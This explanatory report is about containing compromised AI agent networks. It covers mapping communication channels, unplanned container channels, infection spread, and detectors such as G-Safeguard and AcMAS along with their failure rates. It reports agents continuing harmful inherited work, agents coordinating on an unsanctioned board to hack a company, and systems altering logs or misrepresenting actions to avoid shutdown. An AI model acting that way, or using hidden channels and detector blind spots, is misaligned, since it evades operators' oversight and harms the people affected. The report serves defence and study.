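# Which agents to remove when an AI agent network may be compromised

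## What an agent network is, how compromise spreads in it, and what removal means

An AI agent network is a set of AI agents that exchange messages, files or memory while they work. Organisations already run agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and these agents increasingly work together. Sometimes an operator notices that an agent has sent data where it should not, or that several agents have begun to follow an instruction nobody in the organisation gave. Some of the agents may then be compromised, meaning they pursue or pass on aims their operator did not authorise. Nobody is sure which ones, and people need the work these agents are doing.

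The operator could stop every agent, which would end the danger but also the work, or keep the work going by leaving them all running, which would let the compromise spread. Most real decisions involve removing only some of the agents, which risks two mistakes. Removing a healthy agent loses its work for no benefit, while a compromised agent left running can compromise others after everyone believes the problem is solved.

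### Agents and the graphs they form

An AI agent is a program that runs in a loop and is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once. Engineers use words like "plans" and "pursues" as shorthand for patterns of behaviour, and Reid and colleagues use them without implying human understanding or intent.

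An agent uses what it observes to plan its next step, and in a network much of what it observes comes from other agents. One agent's output can therefore change how another behaves. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) applies this to organisations, arguing that a collection of individually safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

Researchers represent the network as a communication graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents when one can influence the other. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), the basic edges run both ways, and an agent's neighbours are the agents it shares an edge with. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each edge a direction. It records the graph as an adjacency matrix, a grid of zeros and ones where a 1 in row i and column j means that agent i receives messages from agent j. Direction matters because influence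 travels from sender to receiver, so an agent that only receives messages can be infected but cannot pass the infection on.

Agent networks have a few common shapes. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a star, one coordinator communicates with all the other agents, which communicate only with it. In a hierarchy, coordinators report to a higher coordinator. In a fully connected network, every agent communicates with every other. Connecting ten agents takes nine edges in a chain, a star or a simple hierarchy, and 45 in a fully connected network.

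The effect of removing an agent depends a good deal on the network's shape. A chain that loses a middle agent splits in two. A star that loses its coordinator leaves the other nine agents unable to communicate, whereas a fully connected network can lose any agent and the other nine can still reach one another directly. Shape also affects how infection spreads. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when every agent saw all of it, because a single agent that resisted broke the chain. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and reaches a similar conclusion, that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast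 compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

### Ten agents that write software

Real networks mix these shapes. One example is a software team of ten agents. A planner, P, divides the work between two groups of three coders, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. A tester, T, checks the code and a deployer, D, releases it. A memory keeper, M, stores notes for both groups. Twelve two-way edges connect them: P-A1, P-B1, P-T, T-D, A1-A2, A1-A3, A2-A3, B1-B2, B1-B3, B2-B3, M-A2 and M-B2.

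| Agent | Role | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | planner | A1, B1, T | 3 |
| T | tester | P, D | 2 |
| D | deployer | T | 1 |
| M | memory keeper | A2, B2 | 2 |
| A1 | coder | P, A2, A3 | 3 |
| A2 | coder | A1, A3, M | 3 |
| A3 | coder | A1, A2 | 2 |
| B1 | coder | P, B2, B3 | 3 |
| B2 | coder | B1, B3, M | 3 |
| B3 | coder | B1, B2 | 2 |

The last column gives each agent's degree, the number of edges it has. Five agents tie at degree 3, so degree alone does not distinguish the planner from a coder.

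Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents. T and A3 both have degree 2, but T has a betweenness of 8 because every path from D to the other eight agents runs through it. A3 has a betweenness of 0 because its two neighbours talk to each other directly, so no shortest path runs through A3.

The largest component is the biggest group of agents still connected to one another after a removal. Removing M leaves the other nine agents connected through P. Removing P splits the network into a largest component of seven agents (M and the six coders) and an isolated pair (T and D). Methods for ranking agents by position build on counts like these.

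### Routes to compromise

An agent can become compromised in several ways, and the first three below need an attacker.

- Injected instructions: the agent reads an email, web page or document in which someone has hidden commands, and it obeys them as if they came from its operator.
- Poisoned memory: someone plants a false or hostile entry in the agent's stored notes, and the agent acts on it later, perhaps in an unrelated task.
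- Tampered weights: someone alters the learned numbers that make up the model, for example through harmful training data, so that the bad behaviour is there before the agent starts work.
- The agent's own deviation: with no attacker involved, the agent pursues its task by means that its operator would have forbidden.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, adds stolen credentials and impersonation to the attacker's options. It also gives an everyday example of deviation, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports a much more serious case from July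 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were coordinating on an unsanctioned message board hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Even if deviation is very rare in any one decision, it can still occur in a network that makes many. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula to show that if each of M independent decisions goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in ten thousand, that chance is 63% over ten thousand decisions. Real failures are probably less independent, because agents often share a model and a prompt, and a weakness in either can cause several failures at once.

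### Sources, infected agents and the reproduction number

A source is an agent that was compromised from outside or deviated on its own. An infected agent is one that another agent compromised. If a hostile web page compromises A2, and A2 then compromises M, A2 is the source and M is infected.

The distinction matters because removing an attacking agent does not fix the agents it has already compromised. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting attacking agents act for one round of conversation and then applying different defences. By the third round, the success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents. If an operator fixes only A2, M may still pass bad notes to B2.

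Agents are also easier to compromise than their ordinary record suggests. Wu and colleagues ran four models through 20 simulated work scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents carried out a harmful action in 0–5% of cases. When they instead inherited a half-finished piece of harmful work and an instruction to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. Asking directly for the same harm produced rates 5 to 45 percentage points lower than that. The experiment covers one hand-off, with a single run per scenario, so it measures how readily an agent continues harmful work but not how far that work would spread through a chain of hand-offs. Still, it gives good reason to distrust the argument that an agent is safe because it has always behaved well.

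How far compromise spreads depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. R is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. In the simplest version, which Wu and colleagues adapt to agents, R = d × q, where d is the number of hand-offs an infected agent makes before it recovers or the operator contains it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the bad behaviour. An infected agent that makes four hand-offs an hour for half an hour has d = 2. If two in five recipients adopt the behaviour, q = 0.4 and R = 0.8.

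When R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller on average than the last. The expected total number of infected agents, including the source, is then 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), assuming the network is too large for the infection to run out of new agents. At R = 0.8, the total is five agents. If the operator contains infected agents in half the time, R falls to 0.4 and the total falls to fewer than two. When R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the threshold. If p is the chance of infection at each step, spread tends to grow exponentially once agents interact with more than 1/p others.

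*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) measured the first step of this process by giving one of six agents a false claim and counting how many neighbours accepted it, over 36 tasks. The average was 0.667 in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, 1.333 with four neighbours, and 1.667 with five, where the network is fully connected. The share of exposed neighbours who believed the claim stayed at one third, so the whole increase came from the extra edges. A false claim is milder than a hijacking, and the network was small, but the same arithmetic applies. With a one-in-three chance per edge, a source at P would infect one neighbour on average, and a source at D would infect a third of one.

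Extra edges raise R only if each edge carries as much influence as before. Niu and colleagues prove that R does not depend on the number of edges when all agents are equally susceptible and each has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. In a small network, R = 1 also does not sharply separate infections that spread widely from those that die out. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and found outbreaks, defined as at least seven infected agents, in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64 and 19.6% at R = 1.20.

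In experiments on longer chains, compromise has spread very widely. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one infected at the start. The infection reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in towns of ten and by turn 6.3 in towns of twenty. When the agents' memories gave the infectious text no special weight, however, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that had private memories and no direct channel to one another, but whose users exchanged documents. In the larger simulations, an attack on assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna reached 60–80% of them, over as many as eight successive hand-offs. That result depended on letting the assistants contact an outside service, which many commercial agents can do.

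### Removal and quarantine

Removal means ending an agent's influence on the others by stopping it or by cutting all its channels and access. On the graph, this deletes the agent's node and its edges. *SAIGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agent networks, describes isolation this way and lists the loss of usefulness among its drawbacks. To remove T, the operator cuts P-T and T-D and withdraws T's access to the test machines. This leaves D, which nobody suspected, with no neighbours and nothing to release.

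Stopping an agent's program may not fully remove the agent. Agents leave behind shared artifacts: files, memory entries, credentials and other objects that another agent later uses. If M has written a hostile note into a file that A2 will open tomorrow, M can still influence A2 through that note after M is stopped.

Quarantine is the milder measure. The operator cuts the channels between an agent or group and the rest of the network, but keeps it for examination or limited work. Cutting only P-B1 and M-B2 isolates all three B coders, which can keep working with one another while someone reads their logs. A quarantined agent can be reconnected if it turns out to be healthy, so a mistaken suspicion does less harm. But containment alone does not make a compromised agent recover. Wu and colleagues count quarantine and reset as ways to stop an agent from infecting others, and distinguish both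 from self-correction, in which the agent itself abandons the bad course.

All this assumes that the operator controls every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. If the network includes a supplier's agent, the operator can cut the channel to that agent but cannot stop it from running.

### What police, epidemiologists and engineers want from a removal

Researchers studied which nodes to remove from a network long before AI agents existed. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) treats vaccination, crackdowns on criminal networks and attacks on power grids as versions of one mathematical problem: choosing the nodes whose removal affects the network most at the least cost. Network dismantling is the search for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. The search quickly gets hard because the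 number of possible sets doubles with every node, reaching about 10^15 for fifty nodes. The ten-agent team has only 1,024 possible sets, few enough for a laptop to try them all. For a team that size, it is harder to decide what counts as a good result, and the goal differs among the older fields.

Research on dark networks studies criminal, terrorist and other networks that hide their members and ties. The police want such a network to stop functioning, so an arrest that leaves the remaining members unable to coordinate is a success even if it was expensive. Research on dismantling networks in general has not settled how much damage is enough. Artime and colleagues list studies that stop when the largest connected component falls to 1%, 10%, 18% or 80% of the original network.

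Targeted immunization protects or removes chosen nodes, instead of random ones, so that an infection cannot spread. In the mathematics, vaccinating a person and arresting one both remove a node from the graph. But vaccination is meant to let people carry on with their lives, whereas an AI agent that its operator has shut down stops working. Results from vaccination research therefore apply to agents only after someone accounts for the lost work.

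Research on resilience examines how much of a power grid, a communications network or an ecosystem still works after it loses some parts. One of the field's best-known findings is that networks in which a few nodes have very many edges survive random failures well but break apart very quickly when someone removes the best-connected nodes. Artime and colleagues call this "robust-yet-fragile". An operator who removes agents by degree, starting with those that have the most edges, is removing the best-connected nodes from their own network.

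Like an epidemiologist or an engineer, the operator of an agent network wants to end the infection and keep the network working. But compromised agents may behave more like members of a dark network than like a virus. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that compromised agents can work through hidden channels and alter logs, and that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown. Standard immunization models do not account for such deception.

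Removing P from the ten-agent team shows how much the aims differ. It would be a fair start for someone who wanted to break up the team, because the coders lose their planner and nothing they write can reach the tester or the deployer. For the operator, it stops releases and still leaves the two groups of coders connected through M, so an infection in A2 can reach B2 in two steps.

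## Mapping the channels that agents really use

An operator needs a correct communication graph to predict what removing an agent will do. Engineers usually have a design diagram showing which agents were meant to exchange messages. But agents also share folders, memory stores, tools, computer networks and login credentials, and through any of these one agent can influence another without sending it a message.

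Suppose that in the ten-agent software team, M saves its notes in a folder, and B2 reads and edits them there. The message logs then show no contact between M and B2, so a map drawn from those logs has 11 edges, while the real network has 12. Removing P would separate the A coders from the B coders on the map, but the two groups would actually stay connected through M.

### Unplanned channels in real systems

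In a paper published in September 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab searched for such channels in software for testing agents. These tests often run many agents at once on separate tasks, and nobody intends the agents to communicate. The study covered 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories, with agents that wrote code, browsed the web, or operated desktops and phones. They read the configuration files to find possible channels, then ran five experiments to check some of them.

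One experiment used mini-SWE-agent, which runs coding agents in containers, software compartments meant to keep programs apart. With the default settings, two containers joined the same internal network. The researchers generated three random markers in one container and read all three intact from the other. An attempt to read before sending had failed, and the receiving container held no copy of the file containing the marker, so the marker must have crossed the network. Disabling the receiver's network stopped the transfer, and the container could still do its own work.

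Harbor, by contrast, also uses containers but creates a separate network for each session, and there the same kind of read timed out. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding ability, two attempts at one task used the same workspace, and one could overwrite the other's files. Some browser tests shared web applications and accounts, which Wu and colleagues list only as a candidate channel. Knowing that two agents run in separate containers is therefore not enough to leave out the edge between them without testing it.

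Wu and colleagues chose their cases deliberately, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such channels are. They also specified where the receiving container should look and ran no AI model in these experiments, so they showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it unprompted. The OpenAI agents that gathered on an unsanctioned message board somehow found one another. Wu and colleagues consider a hidden internal channel, shared inputs and independent discovery as possible explanations.

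### What has to cross a channel to do harm

A channel spreads compromise only if the receiving agent acts on what it receives. The benchmark in the same study suggests that many agents would. Agents in the benchmark inherited a transcript that stopped just before a harmful action, with the command written out and ready to run, and they often continued the harmful work.

In a follow-up with two of the models, the researchers cut the transcript to about its first quarter, half or three quarters. GLM-5.3-flash carried out the harmful action in 5%, 20% and 5% of these cases respectively, compared with 40% with the full transcript. All six of its harmful actions on shortened transcripts came from the 22 of 60 cases where the cut happened to leave a complete command. DeepSeek-v4-flash carried out the harmful action in 85% of cases with the full transcript and in none with a shortened one. This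 is weak evidence that it resisted, since every shortened run timed out or ended unresolved.

If this pattern holds, a channel that passes half-finished work with commands ready to run deserves more attention than one that passes loose notes. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomise which transcripts kept a command.

Wu and colleagues also tested the channels and the agents' responses separately, and never sent unsafe work from one agent to another through a real channel. The transcripts came from a model with weakened refusals, and messages that agents write to each other in ordinary work may have more or less effect. The harm rates of 0–5% on normal tasks are also imprecise, because the researchers calculate that a model with no failures in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 13.9%.

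### Drawing the map

An operator can build the map in this order:

1. List every running agent, with its model version and credentials. Agents on the same model probably share weaknesses, and agents with the same credential can change the same objects under the same name.
2. Draw an edge from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output can become the second agent's input, whether or not anyone planned it.
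3. Add each shared artifact as a node, with an edge from every agent that can write to it and an edge to every agent that can read it.
4. Date the edges, using records of when each agent sent, wrote or read something.
5. Test the pairs that appear unconnected by planting a new random marker with one agent and checking whether the other can read it. Wu and colleagues recommend doing this for runs that follow one another as well as for runs that overlap.

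Artifacts need their own nodes because they outlast the agents that wrote them. If the map shows M's folder only as an edge between M and B2, that edge disappears when the operator stops M. If the folder is a node, the map still shows B2 connected to everything M wrote there. Using a node also makes the map simpler to draw, because six agents that share a folder need six edges to it, compared with 15 to join every pair.

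Wu and colleagues distinguish channels that information could travel along from channels that agents have used. The map should include both. The operator needs to know every possible channel to plan a cut, since a compromised agent may switch to one it has never used. Knowing which channels were used, and when, is necessary for working out which agents may already be infected.

The dates matter because infection travels only forward in time. If A2 infected M at 10:00 and B2 last opened M's folder at 9:00, B2 cannot have caught the infection there, even though an undated map shows a path from A2 through M to B2. B2 can still catch it if it opens the folder the next morning.

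Research on dark networks shows that a map without dates can mislead. Krebs, in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks* (2002), used newspaper reports to map the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The hijackers were an average of 4.75 steps apart through their long-standing ties. Six extra ties, formed at meetings to coordinate the plot, cut the average to 2.79 steps and then went dormant. A map of a week when these six ties were inactive would have missed them, and an undated map of the whole period would have made them look permanent.

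Roles change too. In *The Game is the Game*, Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025) studied 128 people in a drug trafficking network that Italian police watched for two years. Of the ten people with the most contacts over the whole period, only six stayed important throughout. Three became less important, and one became prominent only after police arrested a key trafficker.

### What police maps leave out

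Sparrow (1991) argued in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* that police data on criminal networks have systematic gaps, because they reflect where investigators chose to look. Police analysts of the time identified the central figure by counting each person's known associates. Sparrow pointed out that this favours whoever the police already know most about. An operator with detailed logs for P and hardly any for M would make the same mistake.

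*Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates* (Agreste, Catanese and colleagues, 2015) maps Mafia groups in northern Sicily in two ways. One map links people who had phoned each other, and has 1,716 people and 8,481 edges. The other links people who had taken part in the same crime or had other known dealings, and has 104 people and 2,596 edges. Six of the 104 never appeared in the phone data. The paper reports only seven phone links among associates, who preferred to communicate through intermediaries with no criminal record.

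Agreste and colleagues conclude that high-ranking members were not the most central and often did not appear at all. Their evidence is uneven. By their own lists, the six missing people include one of the four lieutenants and none of the five bosses. They also say in one passage that the leaders had the fewest ties, and in another they put them in the best-connected class. But phone data did miss the bosses in a different Sicilian investigation. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (Ficara, Curreri and colleagues, 2022) maps that investigation's meetings and phone calls separately. Four bosses appear among the 101 people on the meetings map, and none among the 100 on the phone map. Only 47 people are on both.

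The choice of map also changes what arrests seem likely to achieve. In Agreste and colleagues' simulations, removing fewer than 5% of the people on the phone map, starting with the best connected, destroyed its largest component. Removing 5% of the people on the crime map shrank its largest component by only about 4.76%, so the removals cut off almost nobody else. The comparison is rough because the maps cover different sets of people, but police with only the phone data would probably have expected too much from a few arrests.

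It can also be hard to say where a network ends. Sparrow called this the problem of fuzzy boundaries, and thought it made measures of a whole network, such as its density, almost meaningless. An agent network has the same problem if its agents use a supplier's agent or write to a public website. Leaving out these outside contacts hides possible routes, but following every one would make the map too large to use. A reasonable middle ground is to include any outside object that one of the operator's agents can write to and another can read.

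A map can even have the wrong number of nodes. A criminal who uses two names appears on a police map as two people, and Sparrow suggested finding such duplicates by looking for pairs who share many contacts but have no direct tie. This method would work less well for agents, because engineers often create identical workers on purpose. In a star network, every pair of workers shares the coordinator and has no direct edge, so separate workers would look like duplicates.

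An operator who owns the machines can list the accounts, read the settings and send test markers through the channels. Police investigating a Mafia family cannot send such markers. The operator's map should therefore be much better than theirs, at least if compromised agents have not altered the records behind it.

### How missing edges change the rankings

Krebs warned that finding one or two new conspirators, or new ties between known ones, could change who ranked as most central. Later experiments suggest that this depends on the network. *On Rich Clubs of Path-Based Centralities in Networks* (2018) compares the top 50 nodes by betweenness and by closeness (how near a node is to all the others) before and after deleting 1–8% of edges at random. Small deletions changed the rankings little in networks with a "rich club", a group of central nodes with many ties to one another, but substantially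 in networks without one.

Catlin and colleagues instead added random edges to their drug network to stand for contacts the police had missed. They ranked people by Katz centrality, which counts direct and indirect routes to others and gives longer routes less weight. On the undated map, the ranking stayed fairly stable until they had altered about 20% of the network. Rankings that used dates were less certain, especially for people the police had not watched directly.

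Catlin and colleagues did not test the effect of missing people, which may be the bigger problem. Across nine Mafia, gang and terrorist networks, *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (2021) found that leaving out 10% of edges changed the overall picture little, but leaving out just 2% of people could seriously distort it. Omitting a node also omits all its edges, so leaving one busy shared folder off an agent map could distort the map more than overlooking several messages.

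Betweenness is especially fragile. *Consistent Identification of Top-$K$ Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that a few missing edges can disconnect a graph or reroute its shortest paths. But Catlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which both degree and betweenness were fairly robust on criminal data, where the gaps mostly affect people at the edge of the network. That may be less reassuring for agents, because the channels that engineers forget are often shared resources, which can join groups that have no other link.

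The missing M-B2 edge is a case of this. It is one edge in twelve, or about 8% of the total, and leaving it out has these effects (where two shortest paths tie, each counts as half):

| | Real network | Map without M-B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness of P | 18.5 | 26 |
| Betweenness of M | 4.5 | 0 |
| Betweenness of B2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Largest component after removing P | 7 agents | 4 agents |

P ranks first on both maps, so an operator who checked only the top of the ranking would miss the error. But the faulty map is wrong about what removing P would achieve. It also makes M look harmless, with the same betweenness as D, although M is the only link between the two groups of coders once P is gone.

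Most single edges could be left off the map without making it falsely appear that removing P cuts the A coders off from the B coders. Only leaving out M-A2 or M-B2 can cause that error. The three edges to P no longer matter once P is removed, and each group of coders stays connected without any one of its three internal edges. Leaving out T-D would make T and D look separate. An operator with limited time should therefore test for channels between groups before looking for more channels inside them.

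The same gap would make a quarantine fail. On the faulty map, cutting P-B1 is enough to isolate the three B coders, but in the real network B2 can still open M's folder.

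## Estimating which agents are compromised

A dated map shows where compromise could have travelled, but the operator also needs to know how likely each agent is to be compromised. Some researchers build detectors that monitor a running network for agents whose messages or internal states look abnormal. Others start from a failed task and search the logs for the agent that caused the failure. Both approaches have improved quickly, but both still flag many healthy agents.

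### How graph-based detectors work

An agent's messages are easier to judge next to those of the agents around it, so many detectors use the communication graph. They work in four steps:

1. Encode: a small language model turns each agent's messages into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. Combine: the detector mixes each agent's vector with those of its neighbours. In the ten-agent software team, A3's new vector would also reflect what A1 and A2 wrote.
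3. Score: a formula or a trained model turns the result into a number that measures how abnormal the agent looks.
4. Flag: the detector flags every agent above a threshold, or a fixed number of agents with the highest scores.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies these steps to agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Its detector also encodes the messages on each edge, so it treats what A2 wrote to M separately from the rest of A2's output. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours, then estimates each agent's probability of being compromised. After each round, the detector cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags.

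Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations in which they had attacked some agents and labelled which ones. They used prompt injection, attacks through tools and memory poisoning on networks arranged as chains, trees, stars or random graphs. A detector trained on networks of eight agents worked on networks of 20 to 80 without retraining. Their main measure was the share of agents that gave malicious or wrong answers. With 65 agents, the detector cut this share after three rounds from 51% to 12%, and with 80 agents from 23% to 2%.

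The training conversations all came from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and the detector mostly carried over to other models of that period. One exception was tool attacks on a chain of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, where 29% of agents misbehaved with the detector running and 21% without it. All these tests used kinds of attack that were in the training data.

### Detection without examples of the attack

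Operators rarely have labelled examples of the attack they are facing. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector only on conversations without attacks. For each agent, it joins three vectors: the agent's own, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole network. To imitate compromised agents, they added random noise to the vectors of some healthy ones. They then trained the detector to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. In use, an agent's score is

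score(i) = −(1/N) × [sim(i, 1) + sim(i, 2) + … + sim(i, N)],

where N is the number of agents and sim measures how alike two agents' vectors are. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher it scores.

Miao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. Across six attack tests and four network shapes, BlindGuard's AUC was 60–94%, while G-Safeguard, trained on labelled attacks, reached 94–100%. But G-Safeguard did worse than BlindGuard on an attack it had not been trained on, scoring 60–64% on memory poisoning after training on prompt injection alone, compared with BlindGuard's 73–79%.

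These tests also gave the detectors the number of compromised agents, which an operator wouldn't know. Every attacked network contained exactly three, and the detectors flagged exactly three. Miao and colleagues also tried BlindGuard with a threshold instead of a fixed count. Under memory poisoning, the attack success rate stayed at 7% in chains but rose from 9% to 15% in random networks.

A detector that compresses a whole message into one vector can miss a few hostile words. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which encodes each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the whole message. XG-Guard averages the agents' vectors into a theme for the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme at both levels. It then adds the two scores, giving the token score more weight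 when the two levels agree.

Replacing the weighting with a plain average of the two scores lowered AUC on tool attacks from 99% to below 50% in trees and stars. The full method reached 87–99.6% without training on any attacks. Pan and colleagues write that it exceeds 90% in every setting, but their results for prompt injection in chains and trees are slightly below that. XG-Guard also highlights the words that raised an agent's score, such as "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlights punctuation instead. A person can use these highlights to check the reason before removing the agent.

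### Reading an agent's internal state

An attack can also leave an agent's writing looking normal. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore examine activations, the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. Their detector, AcMAS, averages the activations from known healthy runs into a prototype of normal behaviour. An agent's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and this prototype, and AcMAS flags agents that score above 0.12. AcMAS doesn't need the communication graph. The prototype uses only healthy runs, but Xu and colleagues set the threshold using labelled attacks.

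The tests of AcMAS covered false claims written in an ordinary style, manipulated tool outputs and poisoned memories, with up to 40% of agents compromised. When agents worked in synchronised rounds, AcMAS caught 93–95% of compromised agents and flagged 4–6% of healthy ones. The results were almost the same when agents worked at their own pace. Detection accuracy stayed above 97% in networks of 8 to 80 agents.

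G-Safeguard did much worse in these tests. In synchronised networks, it caught 78–82% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 20–26% of healthy ones. When agents worked at their own pace, it caught 49–55% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 45–50% of healthy ones, which is hardly better than chance. That matters for the software team, where a coder doesn't wait for everyone else to finish a round. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a rival detector.

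AcMAS has a practical limit of its own. An operator who rents a model through a company's interface usually can't read its activations.

| Detector | What it learned from | AUC | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 94–100% | Kinds of attack it had trained on |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled prompt injections | 60–64% | Memory poisoning, new to it |
| BlindGuard | Healthy conversations | 60–94% | Prompt, tool and memory attacks, all new to it |
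| XG-Guard | Healthy conversations | 87–99.6% | Prompt, tool and memory attacks, all new to it |
| AcMAS | Healthy runs, plus labelled attacks to set the threshold | 98–99.5% | Stealthier prompt attacks, tool and memory attacks |

The AcMAS figures come from different models and attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Most of these tests also used short questions with known answers. An agent that works on a large codebase for a day behaves in far more varied ways, so detecting a compromise may be harder.

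### Tracing a failed task to an agent

Failure attribution asks which agent caused a task to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 agent networks. Three experts labelled the decisive error in these failures, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

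The best automated method in 2025, which gave a model the whole log at once, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, compared with 12–29% for random guessing. The best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

Accuracy has risen considerably since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3% of the same failures and the right step in 52.7%. Its method links each step in the log to the earlier steps it drew on, then follows these links backwards and forwards from suspicious steps. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, another agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step repeated the wrong total. Following the links led to the agent that overlooked the film. Better models explain part of the improvement. GLM-5.2, the model used for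 *DeFA*'s best result, identified the right agent 62.5% of the time when simply given the whole log.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also trace how errors spread and report the best results yet for identifying the step that caused a failure. They score the benchmark's two parts separately, while Deng and colleagues pool them, so it is hard to say which method performs better.

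Deng and colleagues did even better on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, identifying the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know the cause of each failure, but these failures also seem easier to diagnose. When given the whole log, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 70% of the cases that Deng and colleagues used, compared with 18% in the original benchmark.

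Judging by the original benchmark, an operator who removed the agent that DeFA named would still pick the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Attribution also identifies the agent that caused a failure, which is not necessarily a compromised one. That agent may have made an honest mistake, while a hijacked agent can copy customer data to a stranger and still finish its task correctly. And because attribution looks for the earliest decisive error, it tends to find the source of an infection and miss the agents it infected.

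Attribution is more reliable over many failures than for a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. If B2 is repeatedly identified as the cause of failures across different tasks, that is better evidence against it than one failed release.

### Why half the flagged agents may be healthy

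Suppose 5 agents in a network of 100 are compromised, and a detector flags 90% of compromised agents and 5% of healthy ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 compromised agents and 4.75 healthy ones. If the operator removes every flagged agent, about half of the removals will be mistakes. Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms here because healthy agents outnumber compromised ones 19 to 1.

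A larger share of a detector's flags are correct in tests that contain many compromised agents. In the synchronised test with false claims in an ordinary style, AcMAS caught 95% of compromised agents on commonsense questions and falsely flagged 4% of healthy ones. In that test, 96% of the agents it flagged were compromised. If only 5 in 100 agents were compromised, the same rates would make 56% of its flags correct. G-Safeguard caught 82% of compromised agents in that test and falsely flagged 20% of healthy ones, so only 18% of its flags would be correct with 5 compromised agents in 100.

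False alarms also build up when a detector runs repeatedly. If a healthy agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 20 rounds, and the rounds are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real rounds are probably less independent, because an agent that looks odd in one round is likely to look odd in the next.

Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard did little harm in networks without an attack, where accuracy was 88–100% with it and 90–100% without it. But those agents all worked on the same questions, so the network could still answer after losing one, whereas the software team has only one deployer.

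A second check with the same error rates can help a lot, depending on how the operator combines the results:

| Rule for removal | Compromised agents removed | Healthy agents removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the agent | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| Both checks flag it, with independent errors | 4.05 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Both checks flag it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 2.38 | 63% |
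| Either check flags it, with independent errors | 4.95 | 9.26 | 35% |

Requiring two independent flags prevents 95% of the mistaken removals but leaves an average of 0.95 compromised agents in the network, up from 0.5. Some designers prefer to accept more false alarms. For example, *PropGuard* (2026), a repair method, instructs the model that traces an infection to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than wrongly including a healthy one.

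### When checks share the same errors

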